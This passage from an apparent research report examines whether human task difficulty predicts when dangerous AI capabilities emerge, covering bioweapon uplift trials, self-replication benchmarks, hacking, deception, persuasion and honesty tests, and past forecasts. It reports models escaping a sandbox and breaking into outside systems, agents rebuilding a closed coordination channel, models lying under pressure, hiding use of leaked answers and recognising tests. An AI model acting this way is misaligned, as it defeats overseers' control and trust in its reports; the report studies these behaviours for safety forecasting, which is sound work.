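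Controlled trials measure the danger more directly by testing how much a model helps a person who lacks training. CSIS describes two studies with different results. In one, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used an advanced model instead of only the internet. In the other, 153 people did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of stages.

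The effect on written plans was large, but 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the people with only the internet wrote a feasible plan, the figure for people with a model would be 54%. If only 5% did, it would be 20%.

The laboratory trial doesn't rule out an effect on practical work. Assuming that the two groups were equal in size and that 5% of people could complete all the stages without a model, the trial would have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI help raised completion to about 20%. It could easily have missed a doubling to 10%. The models it tested are also now more than a year old.

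Models therefore helped novices with written work before they measurably helped them with laboratory work. Human training times may suggest the opposite order, since people can often learn routine laboratory techniques in months but need years to learn to plan and troubleshoot a complex experiment. But neither trial recorded how long each stage takes an expert or how many unaided experts complete it, and no published human data rank the parts of a biological weapons project by difficulty.

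AI can be useful much earlier to people who already have training and equipment. CSIS reports that in August 2026, researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. No novice and very few experts could design an entire working genome, yet AI did this part before there was good evidence that it could get a novice through routine laboratory stages. The researchers supplied the rest, including specially trained models, methods for filtering the designs and extensive laboratory testing.

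### The parts of autonomous replication

Once an AI system can copy itself onto new computers and keep the copies running, switching off the original no longer stops it. To replicate, it needs computing power and usually money to pay for it. It must also copy its weights, the numbers that define a trained model, and persist, which means it keeps running when something breaks or someone tries to shut it down.

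In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, which breaks replication down into 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. With only the hardest version of each task, the number fell to 9. The results differed by component:

| Component | Models in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Getting computing power | Could rent servers from cloud companies |
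| Getting money and accounts | Struggled with identity checks |
| Copying weights | Succeeded when security was simple |
| Persisting | Struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably |

Human difficulty would have been a poor guide to at least one pair of these components. Models had more trouble passing an identity check, which almost any adult with a passport can do in a few minutes, than copying files out of a protected computer system, which few adults could do. Banks and cloud companies designed identity checks around things that people have and models don't, such as a face and official documents, so the models' trouble with them has little to do with intelligence.

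Beyond such obvious cases, nobody can properly compare the order for models with the order for people, because there appear to be no published completion times or human success rates for the individual RepliBench tasks. Human completion time is also hard to define for persistence tasks. Keeping a server running for six months may take an administrator only a few hours of work, so the task could count as a few hours or as half a year.

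RepliBench's pass mark also makes replication look closer than it was. If attempts are independent, a model with only a 6.7% chance of success per attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 6.7% chance on each of four necessary parts would succeed at all four on the first attempt about once in 50,000 tries. If it could try each part ten times, its overall chance would be about 6%. Repeated attempts are realistic for renting a server, but much less so for stealing weights, because a failed theft may alert the people guarding them.

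The best models of 2023 had a success rate of about 5% on the institute's replication tests, and the best models of 2025 had a rate of about 60%. In July 2026, models also showed some of the relevant skills outside a planned test. According to CSIS, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking evaluation, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the weeks before, other agents had coordinated through shared infrastructure, and when OpenAI closed that channel, agents recreated it within days.

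The models in that incident were looking for answers to the test, not trying to copy themselves. The incident shows that models can break out of a controlled environment and get into other computers, which would help them obtain computing power and copy weights. It shows less about whether they could earn money or survive for months while people search for them.

### Waiting for the hardest necessary part

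A high average score can be misleading when a capability requires every one of its parts. If the parts are independent, an agent that has a 90% chance of success on each of four parts completes all four 66% of the time. An agent that has a 99% chance on three parts and a 20% chance on the fourth completes all four only 19% of the time, although its average is 79%.

The part of a project that holds AI back may not be the part people find hardest. Suppose a project requires both a break-in that takes an expert 16 hours and an identity check that takes anyone 15 minutes. If the break-in has no domain offset and the identity check is as hard for AI as a software task 256 times as long, the check is equivalent to 64 hours of software work, two doublings beyond the break-in. If time horizons double every four months, the full capability will emerge eight months after AI masters the break-in. A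 forecast based on the total human time, 16 hours and 15 minutes, would be about eight months too early.

Irregular's shorter tests show how this can happen in hacking. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at every attempt to attack simulated networks and to find and exploit flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. But at evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. If an operation required one task from each of the three areas and the results were independent, its chance of success would have risen from 41% with Sol to 52% with Astra, and only better evasion could raise it further. Irregular reports no human results for these tasks, so it isn't known whether people would also find evasion the hardest.

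The part of a task that is hardest for AI may also differ from the part evaluators meant to test. AISI built its Cooling Tower range to test attacks on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, but AISI notes that the model got stuck in sections involving ordinary computer systems, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial ones. The newer version of the model completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

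The parts an AI must supply depend on who is using it. CSIS compares reaching a harmful outcome to climbing a ladder. A laboratory, a criminal group or a government already has some of the rungs, such as money, materials or trained staff, and AI may supply others. For a novice, the hardest remaining part of a biological project may be laboratory work. For a professional laboratory, it may be a design problem that AI can already help with. The same model can therefore give one group a dangerous capability years before another, so a prediction of order has to specify the group.

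There may also be several ways to reach the same outcome. An AI system with a human accomplice doesn't have to pass an identity check itself, and one that takes over other people's computers doesn't need money to rent them. Each route is as hard as its hardest necessary part, and the capability emerges when AI can complete the easiest route:

difficulty of the capability = minimum over routes of (maximum over necessary parts of AI difficulty)

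Both steps in this formula can make a forecast based on human difficulty wrong. Evaluators will expect a capability too early if they overlook a necessary part that is hard for AI, and too late if they overlook an easier route. Human attackers would usually choose the route that is easiest for people, so tests modelled on them are especially likely to miss a route that is easy only for AI.

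## Deception and its human difficulty

"Deception" covers tasks that differ widely in difficulty for humans. Almost anyone can tell a lie in a few seconds, but many people fail to keep a false story consistent through an hour of questions. If completion time or error rate predicts the order in which capabilities emerge, simple lying should be one of the first dangerous capabilities to appear, long before hacking, and sustained deception should come later. Neither measure can predict whether a model that is able to deceive will do so.

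### How hard is a lie?

The closest measure to an error rate for lying is the share of lies that listeners detect. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined the results of more than 24,000 judges who had no training or special aids. The judges recognised only 47% of lies, so a typical lie was slightly more likely to succeed than to fail. Unlike the error rate on a sum, this figure depends on the listener as well as the liar.

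Questioning makes lying harder. Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2008) had people tell a true or false story either in the normal order or backwards. Liars showed more signs of deception when they told the story backwards, and police officers were better at detecting their lies.

For sustained deception, a more useful measure might be how many questions a liar can answer before contradicting themselves. If each question carries a 5% chance of a contradiction, a liar has roughly an even chance of answering 13 questions without one. As with long tasks, halving the chance of error roughly doubles the number of questions a liar can survive. Human results might still be a poor guide to AI. People contradict themselves partly because they forget what they said, while a model can usually refer back to the whole conversation.

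Some skills that would help an AI system deceive have no obvious level of difficulty for humans. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* describes a test of situational awareness, meaning what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. In one task, the model predicts the first word of its own reply to a given text. In another, it judges whether a message comes from a real user or a test. A person could attempt the same questions, but their error rate would not measure how hard self-knowledge is.

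### The order in which children learn to lie

The age at which children acquire a skill is another possible measure of its difficulty. If AI systems also acquire a skill that children learn at three before one they learn at eight, developmental psychology could help predict the order in which AI capabilities emerge.

Children learn to tell simple lies first. In the usual experiment, an adult tells a child not to peek at a toy, leaves the room, and later asks whether the child peeked. *Emergence of Lying in Very Young Children* (Evans and Lee, 2013) found that some two-year-olds already lied about peeking. Talwar and Lee (2002) found that among children who peeked, about half of the three-year-olds confessed, while most of the older children lied.

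Understanding false beliefs comes slightly later. To pass the Sally–Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally doesn't know her marble has moved. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) found that children get half of such questions right at three years and eight months, and about three quarters right a year later.

Children take several more years to learn to sustain a lie. In experiments where they are told not to peek at a toy, young children often deny having peeked and then name the toy. Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) tested children aged 6 to 11 and found that the older ones were better at keeping later answers consistent with their first lie. Children who understood second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what someone else believes, were also more consistent.

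Language models passed written versions of some of these tests in 2022 and 2023. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2024), Michal Kosinski gave them 40 false-belief tasks. Older models solved none, GPT-3.5 solved 20% and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds. Thilo Hagendorff's *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether models would lie in stories such as one where a burglar asks where the valuables are. GPT-4 misled the other person in 99% of the simple cases. When the other person expected a trick, it did so in 71% of cases, and only when prompted to reason step by step.

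Within deception, the order was therefore partly the same as in children, since second-order cases were harder for both. Models became able to handle simple lies and false beliefs at such similar times that it is unclear which came first. The order of deception relative to other skills was very different from children's. Children pass the Sally–Anne test years before they can write an essay, but GPT-3 wrote fluent essays in 2020, when models failed all of Kosinski's tasks. A forecaster using children's ages would have expected models to understand false beliefs much earlier than they did.

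Researchers dispute whether these tests measure the same thing in models as in children. Tomer Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories and found that GPT-3.5 often failed. In one, a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". The model still answered that a person looking at the bag would believe it held chocolate. It may have learned how such stories usually end, because the tests and their answers are widely available online.

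Kosinski's final version partly meets this objection. Each task had eight scenarios, including ones in which the person has a true belief, and a model had to get all eight right, so one that merely repeated the familiar ending would have failed. The test still can't show that a model would use the same understanding in a long conversation where nobody has set out the relevant facts. Children in the peeking experiments also came up with their own lies, while Hagendorff had GPT-4 choose between two answers, one of them deceptive.

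### Being able to deceive and tending to do it

Hacking tests usually assume that a model is trying to succeed. For deception, a forecaster has to ask separately whether it will try. The amount of successful deception depends on the model's propensity (what it tends to do) as well as its capability:

successful deceptions = opportunities × chance of trying × chance of success

Suppose a skilled model fools people in 80% of its attempts but tries in only one conversation in 1,000. A clumsier model succeeds in 20% of its attempts but tries in one conversation in 20. In 10,000 conversations, the skilled model deceives people 8 times and the clumsier one 100 times. An observer counting incidents would conclude that the clumsier model is better at deception.

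Ordinary IRT doesn't suit propensities, because it assumes that a higher value always raises the chance of success. In poker, a player who never bluffs and a player who always bluffs both lose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a band of suitable propensity, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u:

P(success) = A × 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − l))) × 1/(1 + exp(−a(u − θ)))

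Here θ is the model's propensity, a sets how steeply success falls outside the band, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. The curve is also steeper for narrow bands. With a starting value of a = 1 and a band from −1 to 2, a model in the middle of the band always succeeds, one at 2 succeeds about 55% of the time, and one at 3 succeeds about 14% of the time. If the band's upper limit u is infinite, too much of the propensity does no harm, and the formula becomes the two-parameter IRT formula for capability.

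Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to shift the propensities of models from six families, for example by making them more or less averse to risk. They found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. Prompting can therefore change a model's propensities a lot without changing its weights.

None of the four propensities in that study was dishonesty. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since provided tests for 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, but not honesty or deception itself. Such items are also hard to rate. When a second language model judged which levels of propensity would give the right answer, it chose exactly the intended range for only 30.5% of 8,374 items, though both ends of its range were within one level of the intended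 ones for 83.2%.

The main consequence for forecasts is that deception has no single date of emergence. A tendency to deceive can appear in one release, disappear in the next and come back in a third, depending on how the developer trained each one. By contrast, once models can break into a certain kind of network, later models can usually do it too. Human difficulty can at most help forecasters estimate when models become able to deceive.

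### Passing as human

Researchers have measured one form of deception, pretending to be a person, on a large scale. For *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, including describing an image, holding a conversation and naming the main colour in a picture. Judges then decided in 72,191 trials whether an answer came from a human or a machine.

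The study measures detectability as the average of the share of human answers that judges call human and the share of machine answers that they call machine. A perfect imitator scores 0.5 and one that judges always catch scores 1. The models averaged 0.57 on image descriptions, 0.53 on word associations and 0.57 on conversations, so judges did little better than guessing.

The researchers report that the ability to imitate people had almost no correlation with standard measures of performance. They checked this only for image descriptions, using two scores of how closely a description matches human-written ones. The model GIT scored better than BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. In conversation, Blenderbot, an old and fairly weak chatbot, was slightly harder to detect than ChatGPT-3.5. Results from a handful of models on one task are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest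 that forecasters can't infer this kind of deception from a model's general scores.

By contrast, when judges could question both a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo live, they identified the machine every time. It helped that the model sometimes refused a question and explained that it was an AI program. Those refusals reflect propensity, since the model was following its safety training. Judges sometimes failed to identify Llama-3-70B with its safeguards disabled, though they did better as the conversation went on. The two models also differ in ability, so the safeguards may not explain the whole difference.

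Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) shows that a model's measured ability to pass as human can depend heavily on its prompt. Judges talked to a person and a model for five minutes and then chose which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play a humanlike character, but only 36% of the time with a simpler prompt. An evaluator who had used only the simpler prompt would have concluded that the model could not yet pass the test.

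Human difficulty is of little use for predicting when models will be able to pass as human, because people do so without trying. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the task and asked people to pose as machines, judges caught them every time. Success also depends on who is judging. People recognised 46% of the machine-written image descriptions, while a simple computer program trained on examples recognised 83%. Anyone setting a threshold for deception therefore has to specify whom the model must fool and whether that person has software to help.

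### Persuasion and games of deception

Persuasion studies allow a direct comparison with people. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders, who earned more if they succeeded, try to influence people taking a quiz. Claude was better at steering people towards both correct and wrong answers. So a model that would soon look weak at long software tasks could already mislead strangers better than motivated people could, at least in a short written chat.

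Persuasiveness may depend more on training and prompting than on general ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and choosing a better prompt made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the reader. A developer could therefore produce this capability considerably earlier without building a stronger model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

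More recent tests do not measure the strongest models well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of how well models can run an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because models had nearly reached the top of the scale and the targets were simulated people. Simulated people may be much easier to persuade than real ones.

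Games test whether a model can keep up a deception while others try to expose it. In *Among Us* (2025), Golechha and Garriga-Alonso had 18 models play a game in which a secret impostor kills other players and then has to persuade the rest that it is innocent. Models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. People may show a similar gap, since Bond and DePaulo's judges also did poorly at catching liars. But all the players in *Among Us* were models, so the study doesn't show how hard people would find the same games.

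Neither the persuasion studies nor the games rank individual situations by how hard people find them. Like the virology test, they therefore provide no evidence about the order in which models learned to handle those situations.

### Honesty under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures models' propensity to lie. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. The researchers first ask a model a factual question several times in a neutral way and, if its answers are consistent, treat them as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide, and check whether its response contradicts that belief.

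Honesty is distinct from accuracy, since a model that believes a false claim and repeats it is inaccurate but honest. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

The negative correlation doesn't show that greater ability causes lying. Weaker models more often lack a consistent belief, and MASK counts an answer as a lie only if it clearly contradicts the model's belief. Evasive answers also don't count as lies, and they add to the honesty score. Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to how developers design and fine-tune their models.

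Later scores fit that explanation. Scale Labs' *MASK* gives results on 500 unpublished questions, where honesty ranges from about 42% to 96%:

| Model | Honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning first | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning first | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 53% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 50% |
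| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 47% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more honest when it reasoned before answering, but o3-mini was not. Honesty also did not rise or fall steadily across successive Claude models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests on the published questions, reports honesty scores of 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then reported that the more capable Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models.

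That drop occurred because Mythos 5.1 was more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when it judged that the claim would do little harm. In a separate audit of how models behave without such pressure, it was somewhat more honest than earlier models and less likely to claim that it had finished a task when it hadn't. In coding tasks where the solution had leaked into the project files, it used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so more often, although it scored higher on MASK. The ranking of the two models by honesty therefore depends on the kind of dishonesty tested.

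Whether a model lies can depend more on its developer than on how difficult the lie is. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) put models in charge of a subordinate model that refused to complete a task. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor made up a success.

Measured propensities may also differ from those in real use, because models increasingly recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that examined its internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a choice. Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so it is unclear which way to correct the results.

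MASK has no human scores, so it can't show whether models lie in the situations where people would. It also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the lie, so a model's rate of lying doesn't indicate how good it is at deception.

### Do safety tests form one scale?

If a single trait explained how safely models behave, forecasters could at least place deception on the same scale as other unsafe behaviour. Ai2's BenchMIRT found a single safety dimension, separate from reasoning, but two studies that examined safety tests in more detail found several.

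Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for the factors behind the results on their eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, though they chose the names by looking at which benchmarks grouped together. Truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so how readily a model refuses harmful requests barely predicts how truthful it is.

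Their truthfulness factor rests partly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Ren and colleagues class such tests as measures of accuracy. None of the eight benchmarks tests whether a model contradicts what it believes, so the factor doesn't measure lying.

Even refusal may not be a single trait. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four sets of harmful requests and found that models passed three of them more than 90% of the time, which left too little variation to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, they fitted IRT to results from 81 models and predicted held-out results. A standard one-dimensional IRT model gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of 63%. Using separate dimensions for direct requests, requests hidden in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%. A one-dimensional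 model that also allowed for lucky passes reached 72%, so part of the gain doesn't require extra dimensions.

Difficulty also has a different meaning in these studies, because a harder item on a refusal test requires a stronger tendency to refuse, rather than more ability as on a maths test. Ranking safety items by difficulty therefore shows which requests models are most likely to comply with, and nothing on that scale corresponds to human completion time.

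Deception could distort difficulty estimates for other capabilities too, since IRT treats a wrong answer as evidence that a model lacks ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether the pattern of answers would reveal a model that was deliberately changing its behaviour. They used prompts to make models act differently on one category of questions, and their method flagged 90% of those runs and 10% of normal ones. It worked less well when a model changed its behaviour on every question, because the results looked like those of an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Comparing them with the same model's earlier results caught 84% of such runs, but an evaluator testing a new model has no earlier results to use.

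## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities and how they turned out

Some forecasts of AI capabilities are now old enough to check. Few use human difficulty explicitly, but all depend on judgments about which tasks are harder for AI. If those judgments are sound, capabilities should arrive in roughly the expected order even when the predicted dates are wrong.

### Which milestones researchers expected first

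*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers on when each of 32 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. In early 2023, Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, judged which of these milestones AI had met.

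| Milestone | Years from 2016 to an even chance | Met by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 3 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | No |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 7.8 | Yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 8.2 | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 8.4 | No |
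| Explain its own moves in a game | 10.2 | Yes |
| Write a bestselling novel | 33 | No |
| Match the best students in the Putnam competition | 33.8 | No |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 43.4 | No |

The researchers judged the overall pace well. Their forecasts implied that AI would meet about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and Levermore counted ten. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI met the poker milestone in 2019, as forecast, and the milestone for explaining game moves in 2022, four years early.

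The forecasts were less accurate about the order in which milestones would be met. Levermore found that writing and programming had advanced faster than expected, and games and robotics more slowly. Levermore tested the order with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was met, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The real forecasts scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 when Levermore randomly shuffled the dates among the milestones. That was a single shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the predicted order was somewhat informative, but less than Levermore's comparison suggests.

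Levermore's table lists ten milestones that AI had met and 22 that it had not, which makes 220 pairs of one met and one unmet milestone. Researchers had forecast an earlier date for the met milestone in 105 pairs, a later date in 57, and the same date in 58. If ties count as half, they ordered 61% of pairs correctly, about the same as the competition levels in *RIDE* achieved for hard maths problems.

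Nearly all of that success came from four milestones that researchers had expected to be at least 20 years away, such as proving new theorems. Among the 28 milestones they expected within about ten years, they ordered only 52% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. They could distinguish very hard tasks from the rest but couldn't order tasks of similar difficulty, and human completion time has the same limitation as a predictor.

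Some of the forecasts may appear wrong because developers weren't interested in the tasks, rather than because they lacked the ability. Levermore counted only published results, and a laboratory might have mastered Angry Birds by 2023 if it had wanted to. The order in which dangerous capabilities emerge will also depend partly on what developers choose to work on.

AI learned to write simple programs before it learned to fold laundry, although researchers had expected it to fold laundry more than two years before it could program. Forecasting from human difficulty would have led to the same mistake, because almost any adult can fold a shirt, while programming takes months to learn.

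### Later surveys

Researchers soon changed their forecasts for some milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) resurveyed the people in the 2016 survey and found that in 2019 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, at least 15 years earlier than before. Progress in language models may explain the change. But the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later.

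In the original version, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), 2,778 researchers surveyed in late 2023 forecast when AI would be able to do 39 tasks. They expected all but six to be feasible within ten years. The six included wiring a new house (17 years), conducting and writing up a machine learning study (19 years), proving publishable theorems (22 years) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (27 years). Except for the wiring, these tasks seem to be ranked by how few people can do them.

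Ranking tasks by how hard they are for people may also affect forecasts of when AI research will be automated, a threshold in many safety policies. When asked in the 2023 survey which job would be among the last for AI to take over, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. They may have judged their own field by how hard it is for people.

Survey dates also depend heavily on wording. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of outdoing people at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for the probability for particular years put it 34 years away. Wording may also affect the order of milestones, because it doesn't shift them all by the same factor. In a sample of ten milestones from the 2016 survey, Levermore found that asking for probabilities made five forecasts later and two earlier, and left three unchanged.

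### Forecasts of hacking and biological risk

Few surveys cover dangerous capabilities directly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes one that does. The 421 participants, mostly people early in AI careers, estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level in each of four areas during 2025.

| Area | Increase | Median probability | Did it happen? |
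|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of models | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |

The forecasters thought the weapons category was least likely to rise, but it rose in the same year as the two they thought most likely. The table doesn't show which of the three rose first. The increases also aren't equivalent, because the weapons category rose to a higher level than the one used in the questions on autonomy and hacking.

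To reach the high level, a model had to either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known one. Many forecasters doubted that models would help experts develop new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they also doubted that models would give people with basic training meaningful help with known threats. When a model can reach a threshold in several ways, forecasters have to judge the easiest one.

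The participants also underestimated AI hacking ability. They expected a top score of 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025, but it reached 82%. Some had based their forecasts on how hard the challenges were and had not extrapolated from earlier scores. Others thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because these would invite scrutiny.

Specialists did worse on biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

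The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% in 2028, but at 1.5% if AI reached that milestone. By these estimates, experts who thought the risk was low because the milestone seemed distant should have put it about five times higher.

A later panel made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI models from mid-2025. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

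| Group of novices | Median forecast of success at all three tasks | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | 27% | 5.2% |

Virologists made the least accurate forecasts. Their median forecast for novices with AI help was 40%, compared with 16% from superforecasters. The groups were small, so the gap between them is uncertain. But people who do laboratory work every day may forget how hard it is for a beginner, which is a reason for caution when experts rate the difficulty of dangerous tasks.

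The two panels' forecasts together imply that AI would give novices substantial laboratory help in mid-2025 and reach expert level at written troubleshooting after 2030. The troubleshooting came first. The comparison is loose because the panels had different members, and the second panel answered after o3's virology result appeared, which may have led its members to expect too much.

### Errors of date and errors of order

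A forecaster can be badly wrong about when capabilities will emerge but still right about their order. In January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

Within weeks, METR measured a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

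METR's November results put the best models at about one working week, between the two forecasts. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the results aren't a clean test of either forecast. But forecasters can clearly overshoot when they update on a single surprising model.

Other forecasts of the same trend were also too slow. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours. METR had measured 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed.

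Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the best actual score was 74.5%.

These are errors about pace. If horizons grow faster than expected in every domain, all capabilities arrive sooner, but in the same order. The order changes only when forecasts are further off for some capabilities than for others, as with virology questions and laboratory work. Knowing the right order is enough to decide which safeguards to build first, but deciding when to start building them requires an accurate date.

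### A forecast from human difficulty

To predict a date and an order from human difficulty, a forecaster would take five steps:

1. Choose a capability threshold, including who uses the AI and how often it must succeed.
2. Break the capability into the tasks it requires.
3. Estimate how long each task takes a competent person who is new to the target or laboratory.
4. Multiply each time by its domain offset to get an equivalent time on software tasks.
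5. Use the trend in time horizons to find when AI will manage tasks of that length.

The last two steps amount to one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(human time × offset / current horizon)

In a hypothetical example, capability A requires a task that takes experts 8 hours, and AI finds it as hard as a software task of the same length. Capability B requires a task that takes experts 1 hour, but AI finds tasks in that domain as hard as software tasks 50 times as long. The example assumes that AI's time horizon on software tasks is currently one hour and doubles every four months.

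A is three doublings away, so it should emerge in 12 months. B is equivalent to a 50-hour software task, which is 5.6 doublings away, so it should emerge in 22.6 months, about 10.6 months after A. Without the offset, the forecaster would have concluded that models could already do B and put B before A.

The forecast is much less certain than it looks from these figures. Liu and colleagues' results imply that estimates of a task's difficulty for AI based on human time are typically off by about a factor of four, or two doublings. If that applies to both tasks and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the typical error in the gap between them is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 doublings. This is larger than the expected gap of 2.6 doublings, so A has about an 82% chance of coming first. Each date also has a typical error of eight months.

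Different mistakes affect this forecast in different ways:

| Change to the example | A emerges after | B emerges after | Chance that A is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 22.6 months | 82% |
| Horizons double every 7 months | 21 months | 39.5 months | 82% |
| The offset is itself uncertain by two doublings | 12 months | 22.6 months | 78% |
| The offset is really 8 | 12 months | 12 months | 50% |

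If both domains have the same doubling time, an error in it moves both dates by many months but doesn't change their order. An error in the offset can reverse the order without changing A's date. If B's domain improved twice as fast as A's, B would emerge after 11.3 months, slightly before A.

The number of necessary tasks matters too. Suppose A requires four tasks of 8 hours instead of one, each with an independent error of the same size, two doublings. A emerges only once AI can do the hardest of the four, which will on average be about two doublings harder than expected. That adds roughly eight months to A's date and removes most of its lead over B. A forecaster who lists the tasks correctly and estimates each without bias will therefore still predict too early a date for capabilities that require several tasks.

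Human time may also stop being a sensible measure for very long projects. Cotra points out that people can't usefully split an hour of debugging among themselves, but a year-long software project usually consists of many shorter pieces. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. A colleague of Cotra's suggests instead measuring how long a large team would need. Under that measure, a year-long project that splits into separate weeks of work could be easier for AI than a two-month project that doesn't, and ranking them by one person's working time would put them in the wrong order.

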